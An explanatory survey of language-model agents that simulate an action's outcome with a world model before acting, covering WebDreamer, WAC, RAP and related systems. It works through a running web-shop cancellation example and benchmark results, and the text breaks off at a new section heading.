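# Language-model agents that simulate an action before taking it: how forecasts change the choice and how they mislead

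## What does it mean for an agent to simulate an action before taking it?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to act in an environment such as a website, a terminal or a text game. The agent reads what the environment shows, issues an action such as a click or a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. Most agents choose each action directly from what they have read. Some first predict what an action would lead to, then keep, rewrite or replace it. Researchers call this prediction step simulating an action, and a *world model* is the component that makes the prediction.

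The term "world model" is older than language models. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines it for AI in general as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on the agent's actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the definition for agents that work through text. Its world model takes a state and a candidate action and predicts, in words or code, the web page, terminal output or reply that would follow. The prediction is counterfactual, meaning that it describes what would happen if the agent took the action, and the agent may then decide against it.

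### The parts of the loop

Suppose a customer has two open orders in a web shop, one for a lamp and one for a kettle, and tells an agent to cancel the lamp. The orders page lists both by number only, with a "Cancel" button and a "Details" link beside each. The agent predicts that clicking "Cancel" beside the first order will open a confirmation page that names the item, where the agent could still back out. But the click cancels the order immediately, and if that order was for the kettle, the customer has lost it.

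The shop is the *environment*. An *observation* is what the environment shows the agent at one moment, such as the text or a screenshot of the orders page. An *action* is anything the agent can issue, such as a click, typed text or a scroll. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. *Candidates* are actions the agent has proposed but not yet taken, which here include at least "Cancel" and "Details". The world model's prediction for a candidate is its *forecast*. A *scorer*, usually another prompt to a language model, rates how far each candidate would advance the task, given its forecast. The *horizon* is the number of steps the world model predicts. A one-step forecast stops at the predicted confirmation page, while a two-step forecast also covers what the agent would click there.

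In symbols, let $h$ be the history, $a$ a candidate and $W$ the world model. The forecast is

$f = W(h, a)$.

If $g$ is the goal and $V$ the scorer, an agent that compares candidate actions takes the action $a$ with the largest $V(g, h, a, W(h, a))$. To look further ahead, the program adds the first forecast to the history as if the agent had seen it, proposes a next action and applies $W$ again, so any error in the first forecast feeds into the second.

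The agent sees only the current page, not the shop's full state. This limitation is called *partial observability*. The rule that decides whether clicking "Cancel" opens a confirmation prompt is on the shop's server, so $W$'s prediction is a guess based on the page and on how other shops usually behave.

$W$ and $V$ do different jobs even when one language model does both, an arrangement called *self-simulation*. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the world model as the part that predicts transitions; the policy and the reward use its predictions but are not part of it. The distinction matters because $W$ and $V$ can fail independently. In the web shop, the scorer may reason correctly, since a confirmation page that names the item would be a quick and safe way to tell the orders apart. The mistake is entirely in $W$, which wrongly predicted such a page.

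Chu and colleagues also require that a change in the action produce a stable and meaningful change in the simulator's forecast, so plausible text is not enough. If a model forecasts "a page with more information opens" for both "Cancel" and "Details", each forecast may sound reasonable, but the scorer can't use them to choose between the two actions.

### Three ways to decide

The simplest agent is *reactive*, meaning it acts without simulating the outcome first. Many reactive agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions and, as *TreeFlex* (2026) describes it, keeps everything in a single linear history. A reactive agent may reason at length before it clicks, but it doesn't separately forecast the outcome of each candidate action. If the click turns out badly, the agent has to recover from whatever state the click left it in.

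A more careful agent can carry out several actions and go back when one turns out badly. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built an agent that does this on websites. At each page, the language model proposes up to five actions, and the program executes them, returning to the earlier page in between. A second prompted model rates the pages reached, the search continues from the most promising one, and after at most 20 expansions the agent commits to the best page it has found. To go back, the program resets the website and replays the actions that led to the earlier page, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the search raised the success rate on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, from 18.9% to 26.4%. These 2024 figures are a poor guide to what agents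 can do now, but they show that looking ahead helped the same underlying model.

The scorer behind that result looked at real pages, not forecasts, and still made mistakes, so an agent can choose badly even when it sees an action's outcome accurately. On a subset of 200 tasks, the search succeeded 37.0% of the time with GPT-4o as the scorer and 43.5% when Koh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the benchmark's own check for success.

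The third way is to run the same kind of search in simulation. The agent proposes candidate actions, the world model forecasts the result of each, the scorer compares the forecasts, and the agent takes only the chosen action in the real environment. It then reads the true next observation and starts again. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) timed all three approaches on VisualWebArena with GPT-4o, using their own system, WebDreamer, for the third. The ranges below cover the benchmark's three websites.

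| Way of deciding | What the agent consults before committing | Actions per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The history alone | 3.4–5.1 | 68–88 |
| Search by really acting | Real pages | 9.9–13.6 | 749–972 |
| Search in simulation | Forecasts | 4.1–5.2 | 179–234 |

Simulation took two to three times as long as acting reactively, and real search roughly nine to twelve times as long. Some environments are far slower than a website. Li and colleagues cite agents that design machine-learning experiments, where each real trial is a training run lasting hours. A system called FOREAGENT predicts which of two candidate solutions will do better before the training run.

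Simulating an action can be faster than taking it, but the more important reason to simulate is that some actions can't be undone. An agent that searches by taking real actions has to be able to go back and try something else. If it clicks "Cancel" in the web shop just to see what happens, it has already cancelled something. A test website can be reset afterwards, but a live shop can't. Koh and colleagues concede that placing an order is similarly hard to undo.

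*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides a website's state into a temporary part, such as scroll position and open menus, and a persistent part, such as the shop's database and the browser's cookies. An action that changes the persistent part counts as *destructive*. After executing one, the search program no longer tries to return to earlier pages and restarts the search from the current page. It also tries to recognise destructive actions in advance. It treats a button click or a press of the Enter key as potentially destructive unless the label suggests something harmless, like "back" or "search". After the click, it checks which type of request the browser sent to the server, since some types normally alter data and others only fetch it. The label "Cancel" is difficult for the first check because it often just closes a dialog box but can also cancel an order. The second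 check would detect the cancelled order, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

Koh and colleagues suggest keeping destructive actions out of the search, either with a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive or with hand-written rules. That may be enough for a task such as finding a product, but not when the task itself is destructive. The customer asked for a cancellation, so the agent must eventually press one of those buttons, and it needs a forecast of what the press will do. A correct forecast would lead it to choose "Details" first. Koh and colleagues also propose running the search in a trained world model to get such forecasts.

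The case for simulation is weaker where actions are easy to undo. Koh and colleagues give programming and spreadsheets as examples, and *TreeFlex* describes a coding agent that stores each version of a repository in a tree of commits, so it can routinely return to an earlier state. Such an agent can try an action and look at the real result, so a forecast is worthwhile only if it takes less time or computation. On a live website, trying the action may cause the result the agent wants to avoid. But an agent that only simulates can't correct its mistakes during the search. It would keep its mistaken belief about the confirmation page until after it had clicked, whereas a search on the real shop's site would have exposed the error.

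### Where the idea comes from

Engineers planned with predictive models long before language-model agents existed. In *model predictive control*, a method from chemical plants and oil refineries, a controller uses a model of the process to compute the best series of adjustments over a limited horizon. It carries out only the first, measures the result, and computes the whole series again. Gu and colleagues describe their web agent in these terms. Replanning after every real measurement limits how long a bad forecast can do harm, but only if the system can recover from the first step, which it cannot if that step is an immediate cancellation.

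Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, also began using learned models, at first mainly for training. Richard Sutton's 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes a program that learns a model of what its actions do and plans with it, even though the model is often wrong. This planning improves the program's habits, and the program then acts on them reactively, with no planning between perception and action.

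*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) took the training use to its limit by training a controller entirely inside a predicted video game and then moving it to the real one. One neural network compressed each frame of the game, a second predicted the next compressed frame, and the very small controller chose moves to dodge fireballs. The results depended on how much randomness the predictions included. With very little, the controller survived an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the predicted game but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 achieved by random moves. The monsters in the predicted game had stopped shooting, so any behaviour looked safe. With more randomness, the controller averaged 918 steps in the predicted game and 1,092 in the real one. This was an early and unusually clear demonstration that a high score inside a model can mean the model is wrong.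 The web-shop agent is in much the same position when it counts on a confirmation page that doesn't exist.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that uses a learned model to search before every move. It ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. The model predicts only what the search needs, which is the immediate reward, the likely best move and the eventual value of the position, and not the next screen. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched the strength of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them. Searching helped much less in Atari, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

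Researchers brought language models into this line of work in 2023. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao et al., 2023) prompted a single model both to propose the next step of a solution and to describe the state that would result, such as a new arrangement of toy blocks. A tree search then explored these imagined states without acting in a real environment. The method required no training on block-stacking, because the language model had learned enough about blocks from its general training. The approach is attractive for websites for the same reason, since a model that has read about thousands of shops has some idea of what a "Cancel" button does. In the web-shop example, that general knowledge is also probably the source of the error, because many shops do ask for confirmation.

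The other novelty is that the forecasts are text. People can't interpret MuZero's internal states, but Li and colleagues stress that an agent can read a textual forecast, check it, edit it and use it in its own reasoning. Agents that rewrite a proposed action in response to its forecast depend on this ability.

### The test environments

Four environments recur in the experiments:

- **ALFWorld** is a text game of household chores, such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf.
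- **ScienceWorld** is a text game of school science tasks, such as bringing a substance to the boil.
- **VisualWebArena** has 910 tasks on self-hosted copies of a classified-ads site, a Reddit-style forum and a shop, and the agent must understand images to solve them. Some experiments use a subset of 233 tasks that people have verified.
- **Online-Mind2Web** has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. An automatic judge decides whether the agent succeeded, and Gu and colleagues put its agreement with human judgement at 85%.

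The two text games and VisualWebArena can return to an earlier state. Researchers can therefore try a candidate action, record the true next observation, rewind, and give the agent that observation as a perfect forecast. They can't safely do this on a live website for any action that places, changes or cancels something, such as an order.

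## How does an agent choose among simulated actions?

WebDreamer, the web agent from Gu and colleagues, chooses the candidate action whose forecasts have the highest average rating. Its standard version uses GPT-4o for every part of the process, with a different prompt for each.

### One decision in WebDreamer

At each page, the program goes through five steps:

1. It samples several possible next actions from the model, which has the task and a screenshot of the page.
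2. A second prompt has the model discard candidates that are very unlikely to help. The model must keep indirect actions that could pay off later, and must always keep at least one action.
3. A third prompt asks what would change on the page after each remaining action, such as which elements would appear or disappear. The program collects several forecasts per action to cover a range of possible outcomes.
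4. A fourth prompt asks whether the forecast page completes the task and, if it doesn't, whether the agent is on the right track. A completed task earns 1, an incomplete one on the right track 0.5, and anything else 0. The prompt also warns that forecasts may not match the real website.
5. The program averages the ratings for each action, executes the action with the highest average, reads the real page that follows and begins again.

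The loop ends when the model issues a "stop" action, reaches its step limit or keeps repeating the same action.

In symbols, let $C$ be the candidates left after step 2. If the program makes $n$ forecasts for action $a$ and rates each one $m$ times, and $v_{ij}(a)$ is the $j$-th rating of the $i$-th forecast, then

$S(a) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_{ij}(a)$, with each $v_{ij}(a) \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$,

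and the agent executes the action in $C$ with the largest $S(a)$.

In the earlier web shop example, the customer wants to cancel the lamp order, and the page lists two orders by number only. The model proposes four actions, and the filter removes one, a click on the shop's logo. The program makes two forecasts for each of the other three and rates each forecast twice. The numbers here are invented.

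| Candidate | First forecast | Second forecast | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel" beside the first order | A confirmation page names the item | A notice says the lamp order is cancelled | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| "Details" beside the first order | A page names the item | A page names the item | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Contact us" | An empty message form opens | An empty message form opens | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 |

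The agent therefore clicks "Cancel" without knowing which item it will cancel. If both forecasts had correctly described an immediate cancellation of an unidentified order, the ratings might have been 0, 0, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.125, and the agent would have chosen "Details". The rating scale adds to the problem because an action that only gathers information leaves the task incomplete, so it can't average more than 0.5, however sensible it is. A single forecast that wrongly shows the task as complete can be enough to give another action a higher average.

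### What WebDreamer gained

Gu and colleagues first posted their results in 2024, so the success rates below are out of date. They tested WebDreamer on the 233 verified VisualWebArena tasks, 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web and the 104 tasks of Mind2Web-Live. Mind2Web-Live uses 69 live websites and counts a task as a success only if the agent completes every step that people marked as essential. The world model predicted one step ahead because longer horizons had worked less well. In the last three rows, a different model generated the forecasts.

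| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Search by really acting | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |
| WebDreamer, forecasts from GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, forecasts from an untrained small model | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, forecasts from an untrained larger model | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
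| WebDreamer, forecasts from a trained small model | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

With GPT-4o's forecasts, the agent completed 14 more tasks than the reactive agent on VisualWebArena, 11 more on Online-Mind2Web and five more on Mind2Web-Live. (Its overall success rate on VisualWebArena is given as 23.6%, but the breakdown by website gives 23.2%, a difference of one task.) The gain on Mind2Web-Live, five tasks out of 104, could easily be chance. Across all three benchmarks, the agent with forecasts completed 118 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent completed 88, which is more convincing evidence of an improvement.

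Real search completed 20 more VisualWebArena tasks than the reactive agent, and simulation achieved about 70% of that gain in roughly a quarter of the time real search took.

Part of the gain could come from reconsidering the candidate actions, even without forecasts. To check this, Gu and colleagues removed the forecasts and had the scorer rate the actions alone on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks. This agent did slightly better than the reactive one but much worse than the full system, so the forecasting step contributed to the gain. The test can't show whether the content of the forecasts helped or whether the scorer benefited from having more text to read. Separating the two would require a test with placebo text in place of the forecasts. Removing the filter also lowered the success rate, mainly because forecasts for irrelevant actions added noise when the right next step was already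 clear.

The agent's success depended heavily on the quality of the world model. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL wrote the forecasts, the agent completed one fewer task than the reactive baseline on two of the three benchmarks. With forecasts from the 72-billion-parameter version, it completed two fewer tasks than the baseline on Mind2Web-Live. Simulation with a weak world model can thus take extra time and bring no benefit.

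Training helped the small model. Gu and colleagues had a program take random actions on web pages, and the larger Qwen2-VL model described what changed between the before and after screenshots. They trained the small model on 3.1 million of these examples to produce Dreamer-7B, which came within two tasks of GPT-4o on both live benchmarks. After further training on 25,000 examples from each VisualWebArena site, it scored 23.2% on VisualWebArena.

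The same study includes a quicker test of world models, but its ranking scores can mislead. The test covers 141 points in web tasks where researchers know the correct action and have collected wrong alternatives. A world model passes if its forecasts lead the scorer to rate the correct action at least as high as every alternative. GPT-4o and the untrained small model both passed 80.9% of the time, yet the agent did much better on all three benchmarks with GPT-4o's forecasts. Ties may explain part of this gap, because the test counts them as passes. A world model that gave the same forecast for every action could pass every time, but an agent using it would be choosing at random.

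### A trained world model with a learned scorer

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how much accurate forecasts could help by showing language models what each action really led to. They recorded how a person carried out 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on test websites. At each test point, a model had to pick the person's action out of ten candidates. Without the outcomes, the four models tested were right 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o was right 53% of the time without them and 73% when it was shown the page that each action led to.

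This is strong evidence that knowing the outcomes helps an agent choose. Even with the outcomes, GPT-4o chose a different action from the person 27% of the time. Some of those choices may have been fine, because the test counts any action other than the person's as wrong, even if it would have worked.

The same models were poor at predicting the outcomes of actions. When Chae and colleagues showed them a page and an action and asked which of two similar pages would come next, the models chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average, barely better than guessing.

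Chae and colleagues trained a world model on about 14,000 recorded transitions from WebArena. The model learned to predict a short description of what an action changes on a web page. Most clicks change little, so a model trained to write out the whole next page would mostly copy the current one. To produce the descriptions, a program matched the elements of the pages before and after each action and listed what had been added, deleted or updated. A language model then turned that list into a short description.

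Their agent samples 20 actions and keeps the three most frequent. The world model forecasts the result of each, and a second trained model, the *value function*, rates that result. It learned from recordings of successful tasks, where the third of ten steps, for example, had a target value of 0.3. It can therefore detect partial progress that WebDreamer's three-level scale would miss. The agent then takes the highest-rated action, as WebDreamer does.

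With GPT-4o proposing the actions, choosing by forecast raised success on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%. Tree search on the real websites raised it from 15.0% to 19.2%, but took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for choosing by forecast. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, forecasts raised overall success from 9.4% to 13.5%. Success on map tasks rose from 11.6% to 22.3%, but on shopping tasks only from 18.8% to 19.3%. Chae and colleagues suggest that shopping is harder to forecast because each search brings up a different list of products. When they instead had the model rewrite a single action after reading its forecast, success on map tasks reached only 13.4%.

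On 200 of the tasks, they took the system apart, again with GPT-4o-mini proposing the actions:

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44 |
| Value function rates bare actions, with no forecasts | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini writes the forecasts, without training | 35 |
| Trained world model predicts the whole page | 29 |

The untrained world model was no better than having no forecasts, and whole-page forecasts seem to have been worse than none. The full system completed eight more tasks than the agent choosing among bare actions, which suggests that its forecasts help, but a difference that small could be chance. These results agree with WebDreamer's, where forecasts from weak untrained models helped little or not at all. GPT-4o's forecasts helped WebDreamer without special training, so a capable enough general model may not need it.

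### Searching deeper in simulation

Both of these agents normally look one step ahead. A longer search can reveal that an attractive first move leads to a dead end, but the number of sequences grows quickly. With four candidates at each step, there are 16 sequences of two actions and 64 of three.

RAP, the 2023 method from *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, uses *Monte Carlo tree search* to decide which sequences to explore. The search builds a tree in which each node is a predicted state and each branch is an action. It repeats four phases:

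1. *Selection*: starting from the current state, the program follows promising branches until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion*: the language model proposes actions there and predicts the state that each would produce.
3. *Simulation*: the program continues from one of those states, taking the action with the best immediate reward each time, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
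4. *Back-propagation*: it uses the rewards along this path to update the estimated value of every action on it.

In the selection phase, the program has to divide its effort between actions that look good and actions it has barely tried. At state $s$, it picks the action $a$ with the largest

$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$,

where $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of future reward, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the state that the action leads to, and $w$ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose $w = 1$ and the program has visited a state 12 times, trying one action 10 times with an estimate of 0.6 and another twice with an estimate of 0.5. The first action comes to about 1.10 and the second to about 1.61, so the program tries the second again.

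The main tests ran LLaMA-33B, an early open language model from Meta, on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles. The reward combined the probability the model assigned to the action with the number of goal conditions the predicted state satisfied.

| Method | 2 moves needed (30 cases) | 4 moves needed (57 cases) | 6 moves needed (114 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B writes a plan directly | 17% | 2% | 0% |
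| GPT-4 writes a plan directly | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 rounds of search | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Search made a weak model competitive with a much stronger one, partly because the search program, RAP, could abandon a bad start. In one case, LLaMA-33B began by putting the orange block on the red one, which satisfied one goal but blocked another. RAP made the same mistake in its first rounds, then explored other first moves and found a plan that worked.

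The scorer mattered as much as the search, because simulated states are of little use unless the search has a way to identify the good ones. In a separate comparison, RAP solved 88% of cases when it used two reward signals, the action's likelihood and the count of satisfied conditions. It solved 46% with only the likelihood, 21% with only the count, and 2% with no reward.

Blocksworld is also unusually well suited to simulation. The prompt contains all the rules, nothing is hidden, and the program offered the model only legal moves. RAP could therefore write a complete plan without checking any step against a real environment. A web agent that tried this would have to guess what was on pages it had never seen.

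*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, LWM-Planner, that tries to gain the missing knowledge by attempting a task repeatedly. After each attempt, a language model reads the record and writes short new facts, such as "(1,0) is a hole". The program then replays the attempt in simulation with the new fact in the prompt, and keeps the fact only if the simulator's predictions improve. On later attempts, the stored facts go into the prompts that propose actions, forecast outcomes and estimate values.

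To choose an action, LWM-Planner looks ahead recursively. It proposes up to four actions, and for each one the world model predicts the next observation $o'$ and the immediate reward $r'$. The action's value is

$Q(o,a) = r' - \lambda + \gamma\,\hat V(o')$,

where $\lambda$ is a small penalty for taking a step and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. At the depth limit, normally three steps, the language model estimates $\hat V(o')$ directly. Before that, the program finds it by repeating the same procedure from $o'$. It then executes the first action with the highest value. One decision can require as many as 84 forecasts.

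The benefit of learned facts is easiest to see in FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into holes it can't see. In one series of attempts, a ReAct agent kept falling into the same few holes and never reached the goal in 83 tries. LWM-Planner failed four times and then reached the goal by the shortest route. Tree-of-Thought, an existing search method for language models, searched without learned facts and scored below random moves at every depth from one to five, because searching couldn't show where the holes were.

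The results are less clear on ALFWorld's 134 household tasks. Holt and colleagues measured each agent's total reward over repeated attempts within a fixed number of steps, so agents that finish quickly and often score higher. They also measured the share of tasks that each agent completed at least once.

| Agent | Total reward, average per task | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5.00 | 100% |
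| ReAct with learned facts | 8.53 | 98.5% |
| LWM-Planner (facts and lookahead) | 10.42 | 91.8% |

Most of the improvement in reward came from the facts. Lookahead added less, and the uncertainty ranges with and without it overlap. Lookahead also seems to have made the agent less dependable. LWM-Planner never completed 11 tasks, including one on which the agent with facts alone earned a reward of 28. It used about 23 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as ReAct. Deeper lookahead didn't reliably help. Looking one step ahead beat looking three steps ahead on some tasks and lost on others, with very wide margins of error.

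In a theoretical analysis by Holt and colleagues, the reward an agent loses through errors in its one-step predictions can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, this term is 100. They offer the bound only as motivation and didn't measure the quantities in it, but it shows why a small error at each step can matter a great deal to an agent that plans far ahead.

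### When every candidate is bad

All these methods choose the option with the highest score, so the choice depends only on how the candidates compare with one another. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 lead to the same action as scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, even though the second set suggests that the agent should do something other than any of the candidates.

In the web shop, suppose the model proposes only the two "Cancel" buttons and leaves out "Details". The world model correctly forecasts that either click will immediately cancel an unidentified order, and the scorer correctly gives both a low rating. The agent still clicks one of them. WebDreamer's filter can't prevent this because it must keep at least one action. LWM-Planner has a default action but uses it only when the model proposes nothing. WebDreamer's agent can go back or stop, but only if the model proposes it.

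Sampling more actions makes it more likely that at least one is good. When Chae and colleagues increased the number of candidates from one to three to nine, the success rate rose from 7.1% to 17.1% to 20.5%. However, extra samples can't help if the model never proposes the right action.

The test with true outcomes avoided this difficulty because the person's action was always among the ten candidates. In actual use, the candidates may not include a good action. If they include one with probability $p$, and the agent then picks it with probability $q$, the agent takes a good action with probability $pq$. If $p = 0.8$ and $q$ is GPT-4o's 73%, this is about 58%. Perfect forecasts and a perfect scorer would raise $q$ to 1, but the agent would still take a bad action one time in five.

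## How does an agent rewrite an action after simulating it?

An agent that only chooses among candidate actions can't do better than the best one it has proposed. With *refinement*, the agent rewrites a proposed action if a forecast shows a problem with it, before executing anything. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) added this step to WAC, a web agent that otherwise works much like WebDreamer. They designed WAC for situations in which every candidate is bad.

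### One decision in WAC

At each page, the program goes through five steps:

1. A prompt decides whether the agent needs advice. If it does, the world model suggests in words what to do next.
2. The *proposer*, the model that writes candidate actions, reads the task, the page, the history and any advice. The program samples and filters the candidates as WebDreamer does.
3. The world model forecasts one step ahead for each remaining candidate.
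4. The scorer rates each forecast 0, 0.5 or 1, much as in WebDreamer, but also writes a reason. The program works out the rating from the scorer's answers to fixed questions, which makes the ratings more consistent.
5. If any rating reaches a threshold, the program executes the candidate with the highest one. Otherwise, it sends the rejected actions and the reasons back to the proposer, which writes new candidates, and the program returns to step 3.

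In symbols, let candidate $a_i$ have rating $c_i$ and reason $r_i$, and let $\theta$ be the threshold. The proposer receives

$G = \{(a_i, r_i) : c_i < \theta\}$,

and the next round considers

$\mathrm{Top}_N(A_{\text{prev}}) \cup A_{\text{new}}$,

which is the $N$ highest-rated earlier actions together with the new ones. Keeping some earlier actions means that a poor rewrite can't displace a better original. The reasons don't carry over to the next page, because only executed actions enter the history.

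The scorer has only three possible ratings, so the threshold has only two useful settings. At 0.5, the agent accepts any action rated as partial progress. At 1, it would reject every action that doesn't finish the task immediately, so on most pages it would use up all its rounds.

WAC limits the number of rounds. When the program reaches the limit, it executes the highest-rated action it has seen, even though that action did not meet the threshold. The extra rounds give the agent more chances to find a good action, but it can still end up taking a bad one.

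### Two rounds in the web shop

In the earlier web-shop example, choosing among candidates failed when the model proposed only the two "Cancel" buttons. Suppose WAC starts from the same two candidates, with a threshold of 0.5, and keeps one earlier action between rounds. The ratings and reasons below are invented.

| Round | Candidate | Forecast | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancel" beside the first order | The shop cancels the order immediately | 0 | The page doesn't show whether this order is for the lamp |
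| 1 | "Cancel" beside the second order | The shop cancels the order immediately | 0 | The page doesn't show whether this order is for the lamp |
| 2 | "Cancel" beside the first order (kept) | The shop cancels the order immediately | 0 | The page doesn't show whether this order is for the lamp |
| 2 | "Details" beside the first order (new) | A page names the item | 0.5 | This identifies the order without changing it |

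The criticism is useful because it leads the agent to click "Details" and read the real page. If the first order is for the kettle, the agent can go back and cancel the second. The agent could not have forecast which order was for the lamp, because that information was on a page it hadn't opened.

The outcome depends on the proposer's response. If the proposer had suggested only "Contact us" and other actions rated 0, the program would eventually have reached its cap with all the candidates tied, and it might still have cancelled the kettle. Refinement also starts only when the scorer gives low ratings. If the world model had wrongly predicted a confirmation page, "Cancel" could have scored 0.5 in the first round and the agent would have clicked it.

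### What WAC gained

Shen and colleagues compared WAC with a reactive agent and with their own reimplementation of WebDreamer. In each row of the table, all three agents used the same underlying model. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages, and 63 is the number of forum tasks that fits all three results.

| Test | Model | Tasks | Reactive | WebDreamer | WAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
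| VisualWebArena | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 233 | 53 (22.7%) | 53 (22.7%) | 57 (24.5%) |
| Online-Mind2Web | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 300 | 38 (12.7%) | 44 (14.7%) | 48 (16.0%) |
| VisualWebArena, classified ads only | GLM-4.5V | 56 | 12 (21.4%) | 19 (33.9%) | 21 (37.5%) |
| VisualWebArena, forum only | GLM-4.6V | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 8 (12.7%) | 9 (14.3%) |

WAC did best in every row, but its lead over WebDreamer was at most four tasks, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

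With Qwen3-VL-Plus, choosing among forecasts completed no more VisualWebArena tasks than acting reactively. In the 2024 tests with GPT-4o, it completed 14 more on a set of the same size. Acting reactively, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 53 tasks and GPT-4o completed 41, so the newer model may already have avoided some of the mistakes that forecasts helped GPT-4o avoid. This isn't true of newer models in general, since GLM-4.5V gained seven tasks out of 56 from the same method.

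WAC's lead also combines two changes, advice before the proposal and refinement after it. Shen and colleagues added them to WebDreamer one at a time on the 56 classified-ads tasks, using Qwen3-VL-Plus. The reactive agent completed 17 tasks and WebDreamer 18. Adding refinement raised the total to 19 (from 32.1% to 33.9%), and then adding advice raised it to 20. Refinement by itself therefore added only one task, and that gain might have come from the additional attempts rather than the criticism. Testing this would require an agent that proposes again without seeing the criticism.

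A version of WAC that started from a single candidate also completed 20 of the 56 tasks. If this result holds in larger tests, refinement could replace some of the sampling, and an agent could make one forecast per round instead of several. On Chae and colleagues' map tasks, however, rewriting a single action did much worse than choosing among several. WAC may have done better because it gives the proposer written reasons and can repeat the process, but the models and tasks also differed.

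### Revising a whole series of tool calls

WAC simulates one step and then acts, whereas the agents in *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) simulate a whole plan before taking any real action. These agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to external tools such as databases and search services.

The agent proposes a tool call, and the world model writes a reply that the tool might give. The agent reads this reply as if it were real, then adds another call or changes its plan. After several rounds, it chooses a final series of calls, runs them with the real tools and writes its answer from the real replies. The design allows the agent to revise the plan when a real call fails, but Ganapavarapu and Patel did not test this because of the expense.

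The experiment combined two planning methods, one that builds a single series of simulated calls and one that uses Monte Carlo tree search, with each of three world models: gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small model trained on tool environments. This made six simulating agents. Each of the 24 tasks involved tools from two or three servers, and a language model graded the results out of 100. For each planner (the model that proposes the calls), the table gives the range across the six agents.

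| Planner and agent | Task fulfilment | Tool selection | Overall score | Real calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reactive | 46.8 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, simulating | 31.4–38.5 | 41.0–60.3 | 30.1–44.8 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reactive | 66.6 | 58.2 | 56.6 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulating | 41.6–51.0 | 36.5–65.3 | 36.0–52.1 | 1.1–7.9 |

With the weaker planner, simulation improved the choice of tools, and five of the six simulating agents had a higher overall score than the reactive agent. But with either planner, the reactive agent was better at doing what the task required, and with the stronger planner it also had the highest overall score.

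All the simulating agents' real calls succeeded, compared with 78% of the reactive agent's calls under gpt-oss-120b and 84% under Claude. However, a call can run without an error and still be wrong. Suppose the web shop has one tool that lists orders and another that cancels an order by number. The world model has to make up the list, and it might put the lamp first. The final plan would then cancel the first order. If the first order in the real shop is for the kettle, the plan would cancel the kettle instead of the lamp. A reactive agent would have read the real list first.

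Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the overall score neglects efficiency. They add a measure called *execution quality*, which averages the share of calls that succeed with a score for making few calls. Including it reverses the ranking under Claude, where the best simulating agent scores 61.5 and the reactive agent 52.9. Avoiding needless calls is a benefit, but agents that do too little also score well on this measure. Under Claude, the agent that scored 100 for execution quality had the lowest original overall score and made only 1.1 calls per task, although the tasks span two or three servers.

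The agents may not all have faced the same tasks, either. Dividing each agent's total token count by its average per task gives 23 or 24 tasks for most agents, but only 8 to 11 for five of the six that built a single series of calls. The comparison between those agents and the reactive one is therefore especially uncertain.

### Improving a plan against several possible futures

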